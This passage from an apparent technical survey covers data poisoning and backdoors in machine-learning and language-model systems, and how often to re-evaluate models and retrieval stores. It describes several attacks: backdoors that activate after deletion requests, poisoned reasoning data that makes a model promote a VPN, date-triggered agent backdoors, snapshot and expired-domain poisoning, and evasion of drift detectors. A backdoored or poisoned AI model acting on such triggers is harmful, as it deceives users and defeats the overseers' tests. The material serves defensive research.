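The attack was much weaker when the attacker could alter only the training pictures and not the updates themselves. Accuracy fell by at most about 12 percentage points, even when the attacker could alter every picture, and by two to six points when 10% of each batch was poisoned. Pang and colleagues also assume an attacker with a lot of access, who can see the model's state after each update and knows in advance which batch will come last. Federated learning makes it easier to see the model's state, because the server sends the current model to the devices. Pang and colleagues demonstrated the attack only in simulations.

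Testing accuracy the day before the final update would give no warning, but testing the updated model before release would reveal the fall to 27.66%. The attack is therefore mainly a threat to systems that put each update straight into service. Rolling back one update after the collapse might not be enough, because that version would still be sensitive to the final batch. The team would need a version from before the preparation began.

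Old versions can also help identify the poisoned examples. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) give each incoming example to both the current model and an earlier one, and measure how much their outputs differ. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the difference was larger for poisoned examples than for clean ones, and this gap widened when they used older models for comparison. This is because the attacker adapts each poisoned example to the current model, so it affects an older one differently.

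Poisoned examples were also more sensitive to the age of the older model than ordinary pictures from a different dataset were. This could help a team distinguish poisoning from drift. The method would probably not work against an attacker who cannot see the current model and so cannot adapt the examples to it. A team that keeps only its latest two versions may not have one old enough for the comparison.

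### Backdoors that appear after a deletion

Deleting data can activate a backdoor even if nobody adds new data. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people the right to have their data deleted. To comply, a company can use machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen the deleted records.

An attacker can hide a backdoor until after testing by contributing two groups of records. The first group teaches the model the backdoor, and the second masks it. While both are in the store, the model rarely shows the planted behaviour and can pass its tests. Once the model is in use, the attacker asks the company to delete the masking records. These records contradict the backdoor, whereas the clean examples in Clarke and colleagues' experiments lacked the trigger and strengthened the backdoor.

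*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) tests such an attack on four image datasets with four kinds of trigger. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) presents a version in which every record keeps its correct label. The table shows the attack success rates before and after deletion. The *ReVeil* figures are averages over the four triggers, and the *Benign on Label* figures are ranges over three unlearning methods.

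| Study | Dataset | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 17.89% | 99.31% |
| Alam and colleagues | GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6.62% | 96.48% |
| Alam and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 9.24% | 93.75% |
| Alam and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 11.57% | 95.23% |
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8.91% to 13.74% | 86.99% to 89.01% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ImageNet-10 | 10.67% to 14.35% | 80.30% to 82.13% |

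The backdoors were partly active before the deletion, so a team that knew the trigger could have found most of them by testing for it. In the experiments by Alam and colleagues, accuracy on clean inputs gave little warning, usually staying close to that of a model with an unmasked backdoor.

They used an exact method of unlearning, which retrains the affected parts of the system without the deleted records, so faulty unlearning did not cause the backdoor to appear. Retraining the whole model from scratch on the remaining records would presumably make it appear too, so a company that handles deletions this way is also exposed.

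The attack required adding many pictures. Alam and colleagues added about 500 poisoned and 2,500 masking pictures to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 for the trigger that needed the fewest, and about 5,000 and 25,000 for the one that needed the most. A company would probably notice if one contributor asked it to delete thousands of pictures. Screening might also catch the poisoned pictures, because they had false labels.

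Zhao and colleagues designed an attack without these weaknesses. All their records had correct labels, and the attacker had to delete only 250 pictures from CIFAR-10, or 0.5% of the training set. Exact unlearning lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 91.39% to 90.82%. Two approximate methods, which adjust the model without retraining it, lowered it from about 93% to 83% and 81%. An ordinary test would detect a fall of that size, but deleting the same number of clean records caused a comparable fall, so a team might blame the unlearning method and miss the backdoor.

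Neither attack requires access to the company's model. The attacker must be able to contribute training records, have them deleted, and later send inputs containing the trigger to the model. Zhao and colleagues' attacker also trains substitute models to design the records. An ordinary user of a service that learns from its users' data might have this access. However, few participants in Grosse and colleagues' survey gave outsiders access to both their training data and their models' inputs. Both teams tested their attacks only in the laboratory, on image classifiers.

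Deletions should therefore trigger re-evaluation, just as additions do. If a company processes deletions as part of its regular retraining, testing each new version before release already covers them. If it applies them directly to a model in service, it needs to test the modified model before putting it into use. It could group requests to save money, as long as it meets its legal deadlines. A rule that triggers re-evaluation only when a large part of the store is deleted would have missed Zhao and colleagues' 250 pictures. Counting how many records each contributor deletes would be more informative, though an attacker could divide the requests among several accounts.

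Records can also leave a store without a deletion request. A store that keeps only the last year's data removes some records every day, and it could remove masking records before the poisoned ones if the masking records were older. Neither team tested this, but anyone who schedules evaluations by the amount of data added should probably count expired records too.

The evaluation after a deletion also needs to check for backdoors. Alam and colleagues tried three backdoor detectors on models whose masking records had not yet been deleted. With one of the triggers on CIFAR-10, all three detectors flagged the model when the training data contained as many masking records as poisoned ones, but none did when it contained four times as many masking records as poisoned ones. They did not report how the detectors performed after the deletion, but the backdoor should be easier to find without the masking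 records. A team that scanned its model before a large deletion and found nothing therefore has reason to scan it again afterward.

### Measuring an attack by its dates

Researchers usually describe the size of an attack by the number of poisoned records. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, use dates instead. They argue that attackers can often add more records easily, for instance by posing as several users, but cannot make an attack start earlier than it did.

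"Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning" defines an attack's earliness as how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration as how long it lasted. Both depend on when the poisoned records became available, and both include the first and last periods. If a company collects data until December and the poisoned records date from March to May, the attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three. Records the attacker removes count the same way as records the attacker adds.

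The measures assume that an attacker cannot directly set a record's date, though the attacker can still choose when to submit a record, or block a clean one and submit it again later. A company's own log of when it received each record should satisfy this assumption better than a date on someone else's website.

Wang and Feizi use these measures to analyse a defence called temporal aggregation. The team trains a separate model in each period on recent data only, rather than one model on the whole store, and the latest models vote on every answer. Suppose 24 monthly models, each trained on a single month of data, classify a news headline. Eighteen, including the latest seven, choose "politics" and six choose "travel". An attack that began within the last five months could change at most five votes, so "politics" would still win 13 to 11. An attack that began seven months ago could change seven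 votes, and "travel" would then win 13 to 11.

The team can do this calculation for every answer without knowing what the poison looks like or how many records are poisoned. The result guarantees that no attack below a certain earliness or duration could have changed that answer.

To test the method, Wang and Feizi built a benchmark from 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, covering the 71 months from February 2012 to December 2017. They simulated a system that updates every month and classifies the next month's headlines. They used the first 36 months only for training, which left 91,329 headlines for testing. When 24 models, each trained on one month of data, voted on the category, a "sizable share" of the answers was safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier. A similar guarantee held for attacks lasting up to 6 to 9 months.

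The guarantee applies to individual answers, so others in the same month may have no protection. The baseline is also modest, since a single model trained on the latest month classified only 54.09% of the headlines correctly. Keeping the older models did not reduce accuracy much here, but they would be less useful in a field that changes faster. Wang and Feizi calculated the worst an attacker could do and did not carry out an attack.

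The guarantee gives a team more time to find poisoned data. If an answer is safe from any attack that began in the last eight months, the team has about eight months after the first poisoned record arrives to find the poison before it could change that answer. This helps only if the team's tests can detect the poison, and the guarantee does not apply to a single model trained on the whole store.

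A backdoor that waits a year for a deletion has high earliness, but its duration may be only one month if the attacker submitted all the records together. If each voting model learned from one month of data, the backdoor would affect only one vote. A slow attack that continues for two years could affect all 24 votes, and the defence would offer no guarantee against it.

### Snapshots that an attacker can anticipate

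A brief attack can have a lasting effect if it happens just before somebody copies the data. Many developers train on copies of public websites, known as snapshots, and some snapshots are taken on a predictable schedule. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe an attack on snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attacker changes a page shortly before the snapshot, which then contains the false version even if other editors soon correct the page.

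Checking the live page afterwards would therefore reveal nothing, so the team has to check the copy it uses. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's systems, only permission to edit the site and a good estimate of when the snapshot will be taken. Taking snapshots at unpredictable times would make the timing harder to estimate.

Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack on datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some addresses belong to domains whose registration has expired, so an attacker can buy the domains and replace the content. Two teams that download the same dataset a year apart may then receive different data, and one team's evaluation would not apply to the other's model. A team that downloads the files again should re-evaluate its model even if the list has not changed. It could also record a digital fingerprint of each file at the first download and compare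 it with the new copy.

The paper assesses whether these attacks are feasible, but not how often they have happened. Its reviewers for a 2024 security conference agreed that an attacker could poison a substantial part of a dataset at reasonable cost.

The order of importing and testing matters as much as the interval between tests. If a company tests its system on the first of each month and adds a new snapshot to its retrieval store on the second, the system will answer questions from an untested snapshot for about four weeks.

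## What can one evaluation detect, and how often can its test set be reused?

Re-evaluating a model more often helps only if the tests can detect the fault. Frequent testing produces more false alarms, and a test set becomes less reliable as developers learn from its results.

### Poisoned models with normal benchmark scores

A poisoned model can score higher on standard benchmarks than the model it came from. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) took a public set of 1,000 problems with written-out reasoning. They altered the reasoning in ten chemistry examples to also promote a particular VPN, a privacy service, but left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the whole set and asked it for advice about online privacy, a subject absent from the training data.

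| Measure | Original model | After training on the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the VPN when asked about privacy | 0% | 69.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78.0% | 88.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.4% | 51.0% |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The scores rose because training on worked reasoning improves a model of this size. The poison did not raise them, since they stayed about the same when Chaudhari and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples. But a team that compared the new model with the old one would see a clear improvement and probably release the new model.

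The attack's success rate was 22% when it aimed to make the model overstate how anonymous a VPN makes its users, and highest, at 98%, when it aimed to make the model import the wrong software library. In a version that advertised a chemistry textbook, the model never mentioned the book when asked 100 questions on other subjects. Further fine-tuning on clean data only lowered the success rate from 81% to 80%, so an evaluation after the next update would probably have looked normal too.

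Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on their agents with the hidden command. The poisoned Qwen3-8B models' average scores ranged from 0.1 points below the original model's to 0.6 points above it. On one tool-use test, they scored six to eight points lower than the original, but so did a model fine-tuned only on the benign conversations. Four safety and factual-accuracy benchmarks also did not distinguish poisoned models from benign ones. The researchers attribute this to the backdoor staying inactive on ordinary inputs.

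### How many prompts it takes to see a rare behaviour

Suppose a behaviour occurs on a fraction *p* of the prompts that a team might use, and the team draws *n* of them independently. The chance that it sees no case at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing one, it needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Rate of the behaviour | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
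| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A team needs about *n* = 3 / *p* prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a rare behaviour that occurs at rate *p*. Conversely, if it sees no case in 299 prompts, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but only for prompts like the ones it used.

The choice of prompts can matter far more than their number. The model that recommended the VPN did so in 69% of its answers about privacy, so three privacy questions would give at least a 95% chance of seeing the recommendation. If only one prompt in 1,000 concerned privacy, the overall rate would be 0.069%, and the team would need about 4,340 prompts for the same chance. The team would also have to recognize the recommendation as a problem, since a VPN is a normal answer to a privacy question.

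A backdoor is even harder to detect because *p* can be close to zero on every prompt without the trigger. One of Pallakonda and colleagues' agents ran the malicious command on 99.7% of requests dated 2026, but on none of 1,000 requests with an earlier date. Another thousand requests with earlier dates might not have exposed the backdoor, though a single one dated 2026 almost certainly would have. A team can vary the date, the language and the user's name in its test prompts, but it can't try every possible trigger, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word triggers.

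Raising the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, can reveal some of the hidden behaviour. At a temperature of 2.0, the same agent ran the command on 2.06% of requests without the trigger, so 144 requests would have given a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A model trained only on benign data never ran the command in 12,000 trials. The method worked partly because Pallakonda and colleagues knew which command to look for, and they did not test it on other commands.

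Detecting a change in a rate takes many more prompts than seeing one case. A team needs about 3,800 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate from a 3% rate at the usual 5% significance level. With only 300 per version, it would usually be unable to distinguish a rise of that size from random variation.

### What backdoor detectors add

Some detectors look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Trigger inversion, for example, searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains why this search can miss backdoors and flag clean models. An attacker can train a model to respond only to one exact pattern, so a search that finds only a similar pattern misses the backdoor. Clean models also have weaknesses that look like backdoors. In object detection, researchers can find patches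 that fool a clean model more than half the time.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. It samples text from the model, looks for recurring strings and tests them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. By the rule above, no false alarms in 13 models is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

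The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for poisoning that has no trigger but affects one kind of task, such as writing verse. It compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 141 tasks and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. It then samples both models' answers to those three tasks and looks for words that recur in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. It identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had worked well, and flagged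 one of 30 clean models.

Adding clean data could keep this method from detecting attacks that still worked. For 12 of the models, Sun and colleagues kept the 30 poisoned examples but drew the clean training data from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. Most of the attacks still succeeded, but the method found the target task in at most two models, down from eight, because one of the new tasks had changed the model's predictions more than the target task had. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight but took 3.3 times as much computation to generate answers. A team whose data store becomes more varied may therefore need to adjust its detector as well as its schedule.

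Other detectors inspect the model's weights. *TokenScanner* (2026) is designed for adapters that customise an image generator. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) at first flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a lower learning rate than the clean models used to set the threshold. Once corrected for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models. A team that changes its training settings between updates should therefore recheck its detector on clean models.

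| Detector | Poisoned models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Trigger in the Haystack*, fixed outputs | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Sun and colleagues | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, corrected | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |
| *TokenScanner* | 96.55% | 10.95% |

The rates are not directly comparable, since each team tested different attacks and Sun and colleagues included many weak ones.

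Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that adding more poisoned images made a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Detecting and repairing the backdoor required trusted data equal to about 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

Another option is to monitor the system in use, because the attacker benefits only if the trigger appears there. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor checks every command before the agent runs it. In a test of 10,007 commands, it caught all the malicious ones, though these were all the same command. It also wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands. At that rate, it would raise about 173 false alarms a day for an agent that ran 10,000 legitimate commands daily.

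Chaudhari and colleagues found that screening the training data did little against their attack. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the consistency of each piece of reasoning. When the attacker had blended the planted text into the original reasoning, a threshold that removed 14% of the clean examples caught only 18% of the poisoned ones.

### False alarms when a test is repeated

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If a team runs 52 independent weekly tests at that level, each on a fresh sample of test data, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. On average, the team would get 2.6 false alarms. If it used the same test set every week, the results would be correlated and the chance of at least one false alarm would be lower, but an unrepresentative sample could mislead the team all year.

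Testing many things at once also causes false alarms. When Sun and colleagues checked all 141 tasks instead of the three most suspicious, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task in only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones.

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that an ordinary test repeated without end will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model is stable. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in systems where one language model judges another's answers. A common test, repeated after every new observation without correction, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. In streams that did change, some of its apparent detections were also false alarms, because they came before the change.

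The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable chance of a false alarm among the tests. A team that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year can run each weekly test at a level of 0.05 / 52, or about 0.1%. The yearly chance is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, each test requires stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so the team must either label more data or accept missing smaller faults.

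### The price of reusing a test set

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how many labels this takes. Continuous integration is the practice of testing software automatically after every change, and their system does the same for models. To estimate accuracy to within *ε*, with a probability of error of at most *δ*, it needs

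*n* = ln(1 / *δ*) / (2*ε*<sup>2</sup>)

labelled examples. For a tolerance of one percentage point and an error probability of 0.0001, that is about 46,000. To test 32 models on the same examples, the system divides *δ* by 32, which raises the number to about 63,000. Testing 32 models therefore takes only 38% more labels than testing one, because the number of tests enters through a logarithm.

That figure holds only if the developers do not see the results. If they learn whether each model passed, they can adapt the next one to the test set, even unintentionally, and a model may pass because it suits those examples rather than because it has improved. After 32 results there are 2<sup>32</sup> possible sequences of passes and failures, each of which could lead to a different model. The system has to allow for all of them, so it divides *δ* by 2<sup>32</sup> and needs about 157,000 labels.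 Using a new test set for each model would take about two million labels in total. Even with a shared test set, 157,000 labels would be too few if the developers saw more than whether each model passed, such as which examples it got wrong.

| How the team tests 32 models | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| One test set, results hidden from developers | About 63,000 |
| One test set, each pass or failure revealed | About 157,000 |
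| A new test set for each model | About 2 million |

Accepting a larger error reduces the number of labels needed far more than hiding the results does. When results are revealed, a tolerance of five percentage points cuts the test set from 157,000 labels to 6,279, but a fault that affects 1% of answers could then go unnoticed.

Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many of their users, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. Judging a long answer from a language model takes much longer, which raises the cost of an evaluation in the inspection formula.

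Their system counts how often the team has used a test set and signals when the planned number of tests is reached and a new set is needed. Developers can then use the old set for their own experiments. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, instead limits what developers learn from each test. When a developer requests a score, the method compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The method can give only a fixed number of these noisy answers, so this test set must also be replaced eventually.

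### Tests that stay valid however often they run

A team that wants to check its results every day can use a sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a monitor as valid at level *α* if the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most *α*, however long it runs.

Such a test can work like a series of bets. Suppose a team accepts an error rate of 1% and wants to detect a rise to 3%. It starts with a score of 1 and labels the model's answers one at a time. It multiplies the score by 3 (0.03 / 0.01) if the answer is wrong and by about 0.98 (0.97 / 0.99) if it is right. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

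If the true error rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the team checks the score after every answer and stops whenever it likes.

The alarm takes about 230 labelled answers on average to go off if the error rate is 3% from the start, 84 if it is 5%, and 33 if it is 10%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same pattern for a more general test, which detects a change sooner the more harmful it is.

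A fault that begins later takes longer to detect, because the test's score falls while the model is working well. If the error rate stays at 1% for 500 answers and then rises to 3%, this simple test needs about 580 more answers to detect the change. Restarting the test regularly shortens the delay but can weaken the guarantee, for example to a minimum average time between false alarms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, applied sequential testing to deployed models. They argue that only changes that make the model worse should trigger a warning, so they test the model's error, which requires labels, rather than its inputs. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the approach to models that keep adapting after deployment and offers an alarm that works without labels.

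*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average error since monitoring began. Such an average can hide a short rise in error. If the error rate is 2% for 50 weeks and 10% for the next two, the average over the year is only 2.3%. This would matter for a poison whose effect rises and then falls.

In *Who Drifted*, a sequential test raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams and detected each of three changes in one dataset 97% of the time. In the other dataset, it detected a subtle change 83% of the time, which the paper attributes to the limited number of labelled checks. Farran's monitor was competitive with the best alternatives on a standard benchmark but much slower when drift affected only part of the data.

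The guarantee also depends on the test's assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that sequential detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real streams of forecasts. It recommends counting how often a detector raises an alarm on clean data before relying on its guarantee.

In some applications the team can also choose what the test should ignore. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors credit models by taking the number of defaults each month as given and testing whether the model predicted which loans would default. A recession that raises defaults on all loans alike would not trigger an alarm.

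### When new data reach the test set

All these calculations assume that the test data are separate from the training data and have correct labels. A growing data store can undermine both assumptions. If a team collects web pages for training, it may collect its own test questions along with their answers. If a model is 80% accurate on new questions but has memorised the answers to 20% of the test questions from its training data, its measured accuracy will be 84%.

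Drawing the test set at random from the data store can make a poisoned model score higher than a clean one, and a team that chose by score would then release the poisoned model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test records are poisoned, with a trigger and a false label, and both models are 90% accurate on the other 9,900. The poisoned model gives the false label on all 100, and the test counts those answers as correct, so it scores 90.1%. The clean model doesn't give the false label on any of them, and the test counts all 100 answers as errors, so it scores 89.1%.

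Overlap between test prompts and training data can also affect an audit for poisoned data. Some of the prompts in Sun and colleagues' audit had also appeared in the poisoned training examples. When they repeated the analysis without those prompts, the result changed for only one of the 108 models.

A holdout set avoids these problems as long as the data store's sources have no access to it, but it becomes outdated. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on the subjects in its holdout set, and a year later 20% of users' questions are about new subjects, on which it is 60% accurate. Its accuracy in use is then 84%, while its accuracy on the holdout set is still 90%. The new data can also contain poison that affects only the new subjects, which the holdout set doesn't cover.

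A team can add current questions without fully exposing the test set to attackers by sampling recent requests, having trusted people write the correct answers, and keeping those requests out of training. An attacker might still influence which questions appear in the sample but could not supply the answers. When the team replaces the test set, it should run the same version of the model on both the old and the new one. Otherwise it can't tell whether a lower score comes from a worse model or a harder test.

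### Attacks on drift detectors

Some teams re-evaluate only when a drift detector raises an alarm, so an attacker who can deceive the detector can also delay the evaluation. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) examines this problem. In the study, a classifier decides whether each new file is malware, a detector ranks the files by how much they differ from the training data, and analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files. An attacker succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the detector ranks it outside those 500.

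The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and later adds the same trigger to malware. The harmless programs enter the training set with their correct labels because the team retrains on the files that its detector ranks as most unusual. The attacker knows 10% of the original training data and has no direct access to the team's models.

When the attack was tested against the classifier alone, on a set of Windows files, 100 poisoned programs made the classifier accept between 87.1% and 100% of the malware with the trigger, depending on the trigger's design. With 1,000 poisoned programs, the range was 91.3% to 100%.

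Adding more poisoned programs could reduce the attacker's success against the classifier and the detector together. The affected detectors used an autoencoder, as Kravchik and Shabtai's did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder lacked the capacity to represent many different poisoned programs close to ordinary harmless ones, so it moved files with the trigger further away, where they looked more unusual. In one configuration, the average distance of files with the trigger from the centre of the harmless files rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs increased from 100 to 1,000. In another, it hardly changed, so the effect depends on the design of both the attack and the detector.

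The detectors also measure drift differently. CADE measures how far a file is from the centre of each class, while Transcendent measures how far it is from the boundary between the classes, so a strange file can look normal to Transcendent if it is well on the harmless side. In one test with modified malware and no poisoning, Transcendent was much easier to evade when combined with an ordinary neural network than with an autoencoder.

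These experiments favoured the attacker in one respect, because every file that the team added before retraining was poisoned. They still show that the absence of a drift alarm is weak evidence that no one has tampered with the data. An attacker might also send unusual but harmless files to set off repeated alarms, until the team uses up its re-evaluation budget or stops paying attention. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but random fluctuations alone used up the retraining allowance in Dasari's experiment.

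## Do retrieval stores need a different schedule?

A new document can change answers without a model update, so a retrieval store needs checks on each document as it arrives, as well as periodic tests of the whole system. A document can also become harmful later, when other documents arrive or the facts change.

### The gap between whole-system tests

Suppose a company tests its customer-service assistant every night, and somebody plants a false document at a random time of day. On average, the document stays in use for 12 hours before the next test. If users ask a matching question once a minute, the document could affect 720 answers by then. Testing every hour would reduce the average to 30 answers but require 24 times as many tests.

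The test might also miss the document. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, took passages written for particular queries and planted them in a store. The passages also appeared in the results for 12% to 38% of other queries on the same topic, but for none of 40 queries on unrelated topics. A team would therefore need test questions on every topic in its store. Even then, the team would miss a document that somebody adds after one test and removes before the next.

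### A deadline for unchecked documents

The safest policy is to keep each document out of the search results until a verifier has approved it. The verifier can be any program or person that judges whether a document is trustworthy. But checking takes time, and some applications need new documents immediately. Xu and colleagues propose making a new document searchable at once and hiding it if the verifier has not approved it by a deadline.

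A document can be in one of four states:

- provisional: searchable but not yet approved;
- trusted: approved and searchable;
- hidden: not searchable, because the deadline passed without approval;
- revoked: withdrawn from the search results after an alert.

Every new document starts as provisional. If the verifier approves it before the deadline, it becomes trusted. Otherwise a scheduler hides it, and a later approval moves it straight from hidden to trusted. Each document therefore has at most one provisional period.

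The scheduler hides documents that haven't been checked by a deadline, and it runs separately from the verifier's queue. If it had to wait in that queue, a surge of new documents would delay hiding as well as checking. In a test with a heavy backlog, unchecked documents stayed searchable for about as long as the deadline allowed when the scheduler was separate, and 50 times as long when it shared the queue.

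This design limits unvetted exposure, the time for which a document is searchable without approval:

*E*<sub>u</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>p</sub> + *δ*<sub>hide</sub>.

*E*<sub>u</sub> is the unvetted exposure, and *T*<sub>p</sub> is the deadline, counted from when the document becomes searchable. *δ*<sub>hide</sub> is the enforcement delay, the time from the deadline until the search stops returning the document.

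The enforcement delay depends on how the system hides documents. When Xu and colleagues hid them by changing a field in the search index, the delay was at most about 0.43 seconds in 95% of cases, so a one-second deadline allowed about 1.43 seconds of exposure. The system can instead check each result against a separate list after the search, which takes effect faster but can leave too few results unless the search fetches extra ones.

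### How well the deadline worked

Xu and colleagues tested the deadline on stores of 600 newsgroup posts. They planted poisoned passages, ran each of eight targeted queries eight times, and slowed the verifier to create a backlog of about five seconds. The table gives the median number of queries that returned a poisoned passage across five versions of the experiment.

| Policy | Poisoned retrievals |
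|---|---|
| No checking | 49 |
| Searchable at once, no deadline | 34 |
| Searchable at once, one-second deadline | 7 |
| Searchable only after approval | 0 |

The count fell from 34 to 7, roughly in proportion to the reduction in exposure from 4.7 seconds to one. The benefit therefore depends on the backlog and the deadline. Extending the deadline from one second to two doubled the count to 14. When the verifier kept up, the count was 3 with or without a deadline.

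Checking documents before making them searchable delayed clean ones by 6.3 seconds during the backlog and 0.62 seconds without it. Provisional documents were searchable within 3 milliseconds, but during the backlog, all six new clean documents in each version missed the deadline and disappeared from search. Most returned after the verifier approved them, typically about 5.3 seconds later.

A team that can wait a few seconds for new documents would do better to check them before making them visible. If checking usually takes longer than the deadline, most clean documents will disappear soon after they arrive. Provisional visibility is best for a store that needs new documents immediately and has a verifier that only occasionally falls behind.

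These experiments were small. Xu and colleagues also got similar results on synthetic data, but they measured only what the search returned, not what a model then answered. In the runs in the table, the verifier's decisions were always correct.

### Poison that the verifier approves

The bound applies to unchecked documents, so it does not limit exposure to a poisoned document that the verifier wrongly approves. Once approved, the document is trusted, has no deadline, and stays searchable until a later check or an alert leads the team to revoke it.

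Xu and colleagues also tried a real detector as the verifier. It caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages of the kind it was designed for, but only 4 of 64 of another kind, and it rejected 65 of 320 clean documents. In simulated runs with 300 new documents each, it wrongly approved 38, all of which were still searchable at the end.

Suppose a team combines a one-second deadline with a nightly test that finds every poisoned document the verifier missed. If the verifier catches 125 out of 128, a poisoned document is searchable for about 17 minutes on average, almost entirely because of the three it approves. If it catches 4 out of 64, the average is more than 11 hours. Shortening the deadline would hardly change either average, but a better verifier or more frequent tests could reduce both.

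Stricter filtering can do more harm than good. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removed 91% of the documents retrieved for one benchmark. When there was no attack, the filter cut accuracy from 29.1% to 5.8%.

### Removing documents after an alert

If an alert reveals a poisoned document, others from the same source may also be poisoned. Xu and colleagues' system records each document's source, version and import batch, so a team can revoke a whole group of documents at once without rebuilding the store.

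In one test, revoking by source, batch or individual document removed all the poison. Collateral removal of clean documents was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by individual document. Revoking individual documents is safe only if the team knows exactly which ones are affected. If an attacker has taken over a supplier's account, the team has reason to revoke everything from that account and then restore the documents that pass a new check.

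Revoking a document hides it without erasing it, and copies may remain in backups. The team therefore has to keep its list of revoked documents and apply that list whenever it restores or rebuilds the store. Restoring a backup should trigger a re-evaluation, even though it adds no new material.

### Poison in a growing store

Adding clean documents to a retrieval store usually weakens a poison, whereas adding clean examples to training data can strengthen it. In a larger store, a poisoned document has to outrank more documents to be among the few retrieved.

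*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested one poisoned document for each of 3,452 questions, in stores of up to 21 million passages. The table shows how often a question's poisoned document appeared in the top ten results and how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Passages in the store | Poison share | In the top ten | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
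| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The store grew about 210-fold, but the attack success rate fell by less than a third, or about 2.4 percentage points each time the store doubled. The poisoned documents appeared in the results almost as often as before, and Qian suggests that the legitimate documents retrieved with them may have reduced their influence.

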